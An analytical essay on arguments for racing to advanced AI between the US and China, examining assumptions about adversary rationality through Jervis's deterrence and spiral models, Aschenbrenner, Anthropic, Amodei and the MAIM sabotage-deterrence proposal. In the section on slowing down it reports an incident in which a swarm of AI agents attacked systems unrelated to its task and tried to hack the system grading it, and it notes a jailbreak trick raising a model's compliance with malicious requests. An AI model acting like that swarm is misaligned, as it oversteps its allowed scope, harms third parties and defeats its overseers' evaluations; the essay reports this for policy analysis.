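# Assumptions about adversary rationality in arguments for racing to advanced AI

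## Rationality, hostility and the race to advanced AI: the basic ideas

Companies in the United States and China are building AI systems that may come to match or exceed human abilities. Many people who want this work to go as fast as possible justify the speed by pointing to a rival state, usually China. They argue, roughly, that if the United States slows down, or signs an agreement to slow down, China will carry on, and that a world in which China builds such systems first would be worse than one in which the United States hurried. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of or overtake a rival state, while accepting some loss of safety. The case for it rests partly on facts about the technology and partly on an adversary model, a stated set of assumptions about what a rival wants, believes and can do, used to predict its behaviour.

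The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a one-sentence version of such a model in 2023: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him to illustrate the most common fear behind racing, that an authoritarian state would turn a lead in AI into lasting world domination. Andreessen's statement is about what China wants, and does not imply that Chinese leaders act irrationally or would cheat on a treaty. But a listener can easily hear all three claims in it, and each would call for a different response.

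### Four different claims

Someone who calls a rival too dangerous to slow down for may mean that the rival is irrational, in the sense that it fails to choose actions that serve its own ends. They may also mean that it is unpredictable, so that outsiders cannot tell what it will do, for whatever reason. Or they may mean that it is expansionist and would accept real losses to gain power or territory even if it felt secure, unlike a security seeker, which would stop competing if it were confident of its own safety. Finally, they may mean that the rival is untrustworthy and will break an agreement whenever it would benefit from doing so.

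Japan in 1941 was expansionist and, by its leaders' own standards, calculating. Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that they preferred to risk defeat rather than give up their domination of China, as avoiding war with the United States would have required. They made a serious mistake in thinking the Americans would fight a limited war and then settle. But Jervis holds that they did not need to expect victory to attack, because they saw leaving China as sacrificing national survival. The example also shows that expansion and fear can be hard to separate, since a government that believes it needs an empire to survive will sincerely describe conquest as defence.

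A rival can be both untrustworthy and perfectly predictable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that defection is the only rational response if they play only once. The rival's cheating is then completely predictable because the rival is rational. Defection is no longer the only rational response if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely.

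A state that acts out of fear can look aggressive to the state it fears. In 1950, as American troops in Korea moved toward the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene, because the Chinese understood that the United States posed no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders, still sure that their advance had given no cause for alarm, concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain it.

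A partner with no hostile aims can still cause cooperation to fail. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which all the hunters eat well if they hold their positions, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each may fear that another has misunderstood the situation, cannot resist chasing a rabbit, or doubts someone else in the group. States can also be unpredictable even when their leaders are rational, because leaders cannot bind their successors. A state that is content with its position today may have a discontented government in ten years.

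The word "reckless" can apply across all these distinctions. It describes a rival that accepts dangers, such as losing control of its AI, that the speaker thinks a careful actor would refuse. The rival may not understand the danger, or it may understand the danger well but fear defeat more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a passage by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that describes the second case, in which officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was lagging behind. The passage does not specify the officials' nationality.

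### What "rational" covers

Instrumental rationality means choosing the action one expects to serve one's own goals best, whatever those goals are. This is a less demanding standard than everyday usage suggests. Suppose a government values victory in a war at +100, defeat at −50, and the concessions that would avoid the war at −40 (the numbers are invented). If *p* is its estimate of the chance of winning, fighting has the higher expected value whenever 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > −40, or when *p* is above one in fifteen. A government that starts a war with a ten percent chance of winning will look mad from abroad, but on these numbers its choice is rational. Jervis likewise argues that fighting at poor odds can be rational if victory would bring large gains and defeat would be little worse than the concessions. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the odds at even and its navy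 expected to lose half its forces.

An actor can be rational without having reasonable goals. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that nobody could have coerced Pol Pot by threatening to destroy Cambodia's cities. The threat would have failed because of what he valued, so its failure would not have been evidence of how well he could fit means to ends.

Correct beliefs are separate too. Hitler was wrong to expect Britain to make peace in the spring of 1940, but the British Cabinet spent two days that spring debating whether to open talks with Germany, so the expectation was less foolish than it now appears. Being right does not imply good judgement either, in the sense of weighing evidence well. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order.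 His picture of Hitler was accurate, but Jervis finds no clear sign that he had reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the military officials who disagreed with him. Vansittart's own explanation was that he knew the Germans better.

We can therefore predict very little from a rival's rationality unless we also know its goals and beliefs. Japan wanted a regional empire and doubted American staying power, so it attacked Pearl Harbor. An equally rational state that wanted to be left alone and judged American strength accurately would have been a peaceful neighbour.

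### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the opponent expect more harm than gain from it. This is difficult mainly because it depends on the opponent's own estimates of how bad the punishment would be and how likely it is. Either estimate can cause a threat to fail, even when the opponent reasons soundly. In the early 1900s, Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Each faction believed that an American intervention would help its own side, so both raided American property.

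Roosevelt's warning failed because he did not know what the Cubans wanted. In the security dilemma, trouble arises even when every state wants only safety, because the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Germany built a fleet of its own. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable Germany already was to their own navy.

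In Jervis's account, how severe the dilemma is depends mostly on what happens to a state that holds back while its rival does not. A state that can absorb the loss and catch up can wait and see, but one for which the loss would be fatal must act on the first ambiguous sign. American officials disagreed about this when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, known as "the super". Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could have disagreed about the programme even if they had fully agreed about Soviet character.

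Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway toward the Persian–Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. Its author ranked three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He judged building the better choice. He left out the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis remarks that this strongly biased the analysis. Any argument about a race is worth checking for the same omission.

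### One build-up, two opposite policies

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how attempts to keep the peace end in war. In the deterrence model, the danger is an aggressor that underestimates its opponents' will to fight. When they offer compromises, it sees weakness and demands more, and it doesn't believe them when they finally give a warning they mean. In the spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences each wrongly believe that the other threatens their survival. Each makes threats to deter the other, which confirms the other's fear.

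Suppose a rival sharply increases its spending on warships or AI. Someone using the deterrence model will see preparation for aggression and recommend a matching build-up, with no concessions. Someone using the spiral model will see a frightened state and recommend reassurance, because a matching build-up would confirm the rival's fears. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, lecture notes on Jervis's chapter, reduces the two prescriptions to sticks and carrots and adds that often one works while the other makes things worse. The spending increase alone cannot show which will work, because both models predict it.

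One popular answer is to arm when in doubt. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued in the 1970s that the United States would need the weapons if the Soviets were aggressive, and would only have wasted some money if they were not. The argument is valid if arming has no effect on the other side's behaviour. But arming alarms a security seeker, and the consequences then include its response as well as the wasted money. Perle's reasoning therefore assumes that a peaceful Soviet government would have recognised American intentions as peaceful, as Acheson had assumed China would.

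The historical cases behind the models fit them only loosely. The stock example of failed deterrence is the Munich agreement of 1938, which convinced Hitler that Britain would not fight for its allies, according to Good Authority's *The spiral vs. deterrence model in international relations* (2024). Jervis thinks war with Hitler would have come even if each side had read the other correctly. He is nearly as doubtful about 1914, the stock example of a spiral, because Germany might have gone to war anyway. Mounting hostility doesn't prove that a spiral is at work, either. The United States and Japan exchanged escalating threats through the 1930s, but Jervis thinks these mostly revealed an existing conflict of aims.

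He concludes that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about the particular rival's intentions. Most scholars accept that both processes occur. It is hard to tell an expansionist state from one that seeks security, and the MIT notes add an intermediate type, the aggressor that does not know it is one. They call such states "neurotic" and "Wilhelmine", after the Kaiser's Germany, and suggest that conciliation may be safer with them than firmness. Because these states do not see themselves as aggressors, they will not take a concession as proof that the other side has recognized their aggression and lost the will to resist it. The notes also warn against conceding anything that would strengthen the rival for its next demand. This warning also applies to AI, where a lead may help its holder to extend the lead.

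Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders find their own good intentions obvious, and they notice troop movements more than withdrawals. He bases this judgement on cases and acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations and a state's intentions can remain obscure even when all its records are open. His judgement gives some reason to re-examine an alarming model of an adversary, but it cannot show that any particular model is wrong.

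### What the race is for, and who is ahead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research would speed up the development of its successors. Whoever reached superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. President Trump expressed a version of this idea in September 2026 when he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

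Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether such an advantage is attainable, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. But belief in the advantage can motivate a race even if the belief is false. If a government thinks coming second means subjection, then holding back while its rival races is the worst possible outcome, and it has a strong motive to race even if it wants only safety, much as the hydrogen bomb's advocates did. Racing under those conditions is therefore weak evidence that a state is expansionist.

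In late 2026 the United States leads China by between a few months and most of a year. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by May, about eight months behind, though the gap looked more like two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model has since scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. In December, however, it still trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The gap also varies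 by field. In the hacking tests of *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, did significantly worse than the newest frontier models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone deciding whether to slow down should estimate the gap that would remain if American companies slowed. Part of China's progress comes from American work, through smuggled chips and through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, so China's speed depends partly on America's.

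## The case for racing because rivals cannot be trusted or restrained

People who argue for racing see a lead of a few months as a reason for haste, because they think China could close the gap quickly and would do great harm with what it gained. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and detailed version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. *2028*, a policy paper from the AI developer Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. That September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he did not want to give up the American lead.

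These texts stress different steps, but together they make roughly this argument:

1. Very advanced AI will give whoever has it first a large, perhaps decisive, military and economic advantage.
2. China is close enough to get there first if the United States slows down by much.
3. The Communist Party would use the advantage to dominate other countries, or at least nobody can rule this out.
4. No agreement would reliably stop it from trying, because cheating would pay and would be hard to detect.
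5. Domination by such a government would be nearly impossible to undo, so it is worse than the added risk of moving fast.

The United States should therefore keep its lead and refuse any slowdown that would cost it the lead.

The argument for racing permits more caution than the word "racing" suggests. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it can use some of that time for safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment to check its systems. Anthropic likewise warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate.

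### What the winner would gain

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to give as large a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a much shorter lead in superintelligence would be enough because superintelligent systems could compress a century of military research into less than a decade.

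Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its case does not show whether such a lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, because better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He grants that nobody knows the limits of the science. James Fearon disputes the claim that such a lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

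Anthropic makes a more modest claim in its paper. It expects a continuing contest for advantage, and cautions that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already built, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure before anyone else had access to the model. Such an advantage might last only months, but it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

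When a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary, but said that winning would itself help with the risks. Within days he was calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Even so, the White House set up a hotline with China later that month for reporting AI incidents.

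Some advocates of racing see a commercial prize as well as a military one. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says the race can be won either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on. He argues that China already leads in downloadable models and gains leverage over the developing countries that adopt them. This version of the argument assumes only that China would use its market position as other powers have used theirs, not that China is aggressive.

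### Whether China could get there first

In 2024 Aschenbrenner conceded that American laboratories were well ahead, but he expected this to change if the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He argued that China could then build faster, because in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms, because American laboratories guarded them so poorly. He was not certain that Beijing would mobilise, and allowed that the government might be incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation, but he thought the United States should plan for a full Chinese effort.

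Two years later Anthropic could point to specific actions by Chinese companies. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Chinese laboratories had also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry calls the accusation of industrial-scale distillation groundless, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

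If Anthropic is right, however, how close China is depends heavily on what the United States permits. In its paper, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and argues that stricter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor within American control. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, used this point against opponents of regulation, saying in a statement on American AI leadership that the real risk to the lead was filling Chinese data centres with American chips, not a state law that covered only the largest companies. A person can therefore accept that China is close behind and still favour strict rules at home.

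### What the party might do with a lead

Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but he gives reasons to fear them: the camps that held a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance, Xi Jinping's indefinite rule, the threat to take Taiwan by force, and the goal of a world order centred on China. He allows that the party might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence, but the history of similar dictatorships makes him unwilling to count on it.

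Most of this evidence concerns how the party treats people inside China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes this objection to Amodei, who fears a Chinese lead but concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. Advocates can reply that repression spreads beyond China. According to Anthropic, Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent, and AI would remove the need for the many human enforcers that repression has depended on.

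They can also say that the party's record at home shows how little restrains it. A government that answers to no independent court, free press or competitive election at home would not have to answer to one when deciding how to use a military advantage abroad. This is a fair reason to worry about what the party could do unchecked, but it is weaker evidence of what the party wants.

China's military build-up is more direct evidence. Anthropic reports that Chinese strategists see AI as the means to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles and support cyberattacks, and could field a new capability within weeks. But a state that wanted only security might make the same purchases if it faced a stronger American military. The threat to Taiwan is harder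 to explain this way, although Beijing regards the island as its own territory and would call its aim defensive.

Another version of the argument is that power creates ambition. In the discussion around Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, the claim is that China's aims may have stayed limited only because it lacked the means, such as naval superiority, and that a state that could take over the world with almost no loss to itself would do so. The past moderation of Chinese foreign policy would then be poor evidence about how China would act with superintelligence. But if this is true of states in general, it is also true of the United States. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this. He writes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, and he trusts democracies for their ability to correct mistakes, not simply because their values are better.

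Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders preferred (Clark, 2025). On this view, a Chinese lead would be harmful even if Beijing did not intend to harm anyone.

### Why a treaty might fail

Aschenbrenner's main argument against a treaty applies even if China is honest. He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also see that a state that falls months behind may never catch up. Each government then has reason to start a secret crash programme and to fear that the other has started one.

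He compares this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained a decisive edge by building more in secret. If they had agreed to keep none, a hidden programme could have given one side that edge. An AI treaty would be like the agreement to keep none if a few months' lead is decisive. If it isn't, a cheat would gain less and a treaty would be easier to sustain, so the fourth premise depends largely on the first.

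Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a state that censors its press and punishes dissent has fewer people who could safely expose a hidden programme. Outsiders already know little about safety work in Chinese laboratories. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

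Anthropic's examples of smuggling and distillation suggest bad faith, but they are imperfect evidence of whether China would keep a treaty. They mostly show companies evading restrictions that the United States imposed and China never accepted. The use of data centres in South-East Asia does not break American rules, which cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A government's breach of a treaty it had signed, such as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, would be stronger evidence.

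Most of these writers do not rule out agreements for good, but they want to secure the lead before bargaining. Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on dangerous uses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to talks in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" and said the lead was why China was interested in discussing AI guardrails.

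### The cost of being wrong once

Past dictatorships were vulnerable to coups, uprisings and soldiers' reluctance to fire on crowds. Aschenbrenner fears that AI would remove these vulnerabilities. A ruler whose robotic police and soldiers were built to obey would not face mutiny, and surveillance could identify any opponent before a movement formed. If he is right, a mistaken judgement that the party was harmless could never be corrected.

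Advocates of racing can make their case without showing that subjugation by China is likely. To take invented numbers, suppose that slowing down would raise the chance of a decisive Chinese lead by 30 percentage points, and that there is a one in five chance that the Chinese Communist Party would use such a lead to subjugate other countries. Slowing down would then raise the risk of subjugation by six points. Anyone who thought subjugation and losing control of AI equally bad should prefer to race if racing added less than six points to the chance of losing control. For someone who put the chance that the party would use its lead this way at one in 20, the threshold would be 1.5 points.

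This is the best reason for acting on suspicion alone, but it requires an estimate of the danger from racing as well, and most of these texts give none. It also treats the 30 points as fixed and, like Richard Perle's advice to arm when in doubt, ignores how the rival responds when it sees the other side speed up.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei accepts much of this argument but still wants to slow down, for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading its performance. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take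 over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

He proposes three steps. Each leading company should give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments should then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

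In the second step, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed by more. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why this would be so bad. The Chinese projects, he writes, "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, so the risk is that people lose control of it. If the projects avoid that outcome, he expects them to have the means to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

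In the passage, a reckless rival might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or with luck it might avoid disaster and become dominant. Amodei predicts recklessness but says only that China would be able to dominate. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how an advantage in models would become military superiority when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also matter.

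Anthropic's paper contains some evidence for the prediction that rivals will be reckless. A US government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But the test measured protection against misuse, and a company could be careless about misuse yet careful about losing control. Amodei's account of the American record also weakens the contrast. He says that incidents similar to the one at OpenAI, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

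In this argument, how much American developers can slow down depends on the size of their lead over China. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra estimates that the lead is six to nine months, and that it would be about 18 months if Chinese companies could not distil American models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. By these estimates, the present lead is too short for even one extra year, and ending distillation would allow one year but not two.

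Amodei therefore pairs the slowdown with measures to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. According to Global Times, he expects such measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. The newspaper attributes his position to commercial interest.

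Amodei restated the limit in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It does propose legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) answers that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland would pause first and negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, which is close to Amodei's rule.

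### Which claims the sources make

The table sorts the texts by the four claims set out earlier and adds recklessness because Amodei relies on it. Andreessen's entry draws on his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he argues that China sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread that system abroad.

| Source | Irrational | Unpredictable | Expansionist | Untrustworthy | Reckless | Evidence about China |
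|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | No | No | Stated | No | No | Surveillance at home; telecom networks and loans abroad |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No | Stated: intentions unknown | Stated for Taiwan, implied beyond it | Stated of any state in a close race | Raised as a possibility | Repression, censorship, Taiwan, the history of dictatorships |
| Review Commission's recommendation, 2024 | No | No | Implied | No | No | None in the recommendation itself |
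| Anthropic, May 2026 | No | No | Implied | Stated of companies, implied of the state | Stated of companies | Xinjiang, military purchases, smuggling, distillation, safety tests |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No | No | Implied | Implied | Stated | None for recklessness in the key passage; drones as a means of domination |
| Trump, September 2026 | No | No | Implied | No | No | None about China's aims |

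None of the six calls China's leaders irrational. Claims of hostility are common, but more often implied than stated. The charges of recklessness and bad faith come mainly from Anthropic and its chief executive. Several of the arguments assume a rival that calculates well. Aschenbrenner's deal would work only if Chinese leaders could recognise that they had lost and choose the better of their remaining options. Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched, because pressing ahead would then be rational for both.

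## The case that rivals can be deterred or bargained with

If Chinese leaders are shrewd enough to accept Aschenbrenner's bargain once they have lost, they are probably shrewd enough to see the loss coming and try to prevent it. Two groups of writers start from this idea and conclude that the United States should not race. One group would use threats to deter China, and expects China to deter the United States in the same way. The other thinks China largely responds to what the United States does, so American restraint would make Chinese restraint more likely.

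### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They offer it as an alternative to the "Manhattan Project" that the Review Commission had recommended. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

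*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would have reason to fear a US "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their own successors. If the United States lost control of the process, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If it kept control, it might acquire weapons that could disarm China. Beijing would therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome it thought more likely. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered a similar step, crippling China's nuclear programme.

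Beijing would also have to know about the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be fairly easy, because very large data centres are visible from satellites, and a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let spies into most AI companies.

Finally, Beijing would need a way to stop the project. It could begin quietly, using insiders or hackers to corrupt the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the Americans might blame bad luck. If this failed, China could openly attack a data centre's cooling software or nearby power stations, then fire missiles at the data centre, and at the extreme threaten targets unrelated to AI. The Americans could bury their computers, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred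 billion dollars.

If Washington expects all this, it has little reason to start. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese project, so the two countries end up in a standoff without negotiating one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists, but they don't expect it to stay stable by itself. They want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. The precedent for not fortifying them is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want inspections, so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots. The standoff is supposed to last some years, while the two sides work out something safer.

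MAIM requires China to weigh the consequences of its actions, but not to be peaceful. Even a government that wanted to rule the world would have a reason to hold back if it expected others to wreck the attempt, though Hendrycks and colleagues trace competition between states more to insecurity than to a desire for dominance. They write that dangerous AI capabilities must stay with "rational actors", which is one reason they want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue regimes.

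### Whether Chinese leaders would reason this way

A rival can be rational and still not behave as MAIM predicts, because it may not believe that superintelligence is coming or that it would be decisive. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine how the United States might respond if Beijing took the lead. Using that response to predict Chinese behaviour is mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent sees and weighs things as we do.

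Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough probabilities for each step, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China expected this, there is a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American development enough to delay it by at least six months. If it did so, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. By these estimates, the chance of all three is about 25 percent. The numbers are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a prediction that depends on several government decisions can be unlikely to come true even when each step is more likely than not.

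Delaney has doubts about the first step because influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might also report accurately what an American laboratory was doing without anyone in Beijing understanding what it would mean for the balance of power.

The doubts about the other two steps are more about what each government would be willing to do. China might prefer to steal the American models and catch up rather than attack American soil, which could start a nuclear war. Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, or American hawks might prevail because backing down would look weak.

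Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they accept that a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival's laboratories, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

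Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies need no special excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare attacks on them, since this is already their job. They add that many American analysts understand the stakes, so we should assume that Chinese analysts do too. The first point is persuasive, but the second is mirror-imaging again. Even if it is right about analysts, political leaders would decide whether to attack.

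### Whether the threat would be enough

A different objection applies even if China and the United States both reason well. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead.

Even a high chance of sabotage may not deter a rational government. Suppose a government values success in a bid for dominance at 90, and values both giving up and being sabotaged at zero. If sabotage would succeed nine times out of ten, trying is still worth 9 on average, so a rational government would try. To deter it, sabotage would have to do harm beyond the loss of the project. In this example that harm would have to exceed 10, because a nine in ten chance of losing 10 cancels out a one in ten chance of gaining 90.

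Part of the extra cost is wasted money, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that protecting a project against attack would be expensive even if no attack came. They also say that rivals would respond with steadily harsher measures, and they doubt that any government expecting this would continue. This answers the objection, but the harsher measures include missile strikes and threats against targets unrelated to AI, so the measures that deter best also carry the greatest risk of war.

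Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. If states directed their threats at the riskiest methods, above all intelligence recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. They add that a rival that fortified its data centres and refused inspections would confirm that its intentions were belligerent. This last claim is doubtful, because a government that wanted only security would also have good reason to fortify its data centres if its opponents had just threatened to sabotage them.

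### Whether each side could see enough

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that the United States and China would often misjudge each other's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because the company had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts that end before a rival understands them, and it happens in many laboratories, which are hard to watch at once. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Each side also has a reason to spread false information about its work, and it may be hard to tell whether a spy was sent to measure a rival's progress or to steal it.

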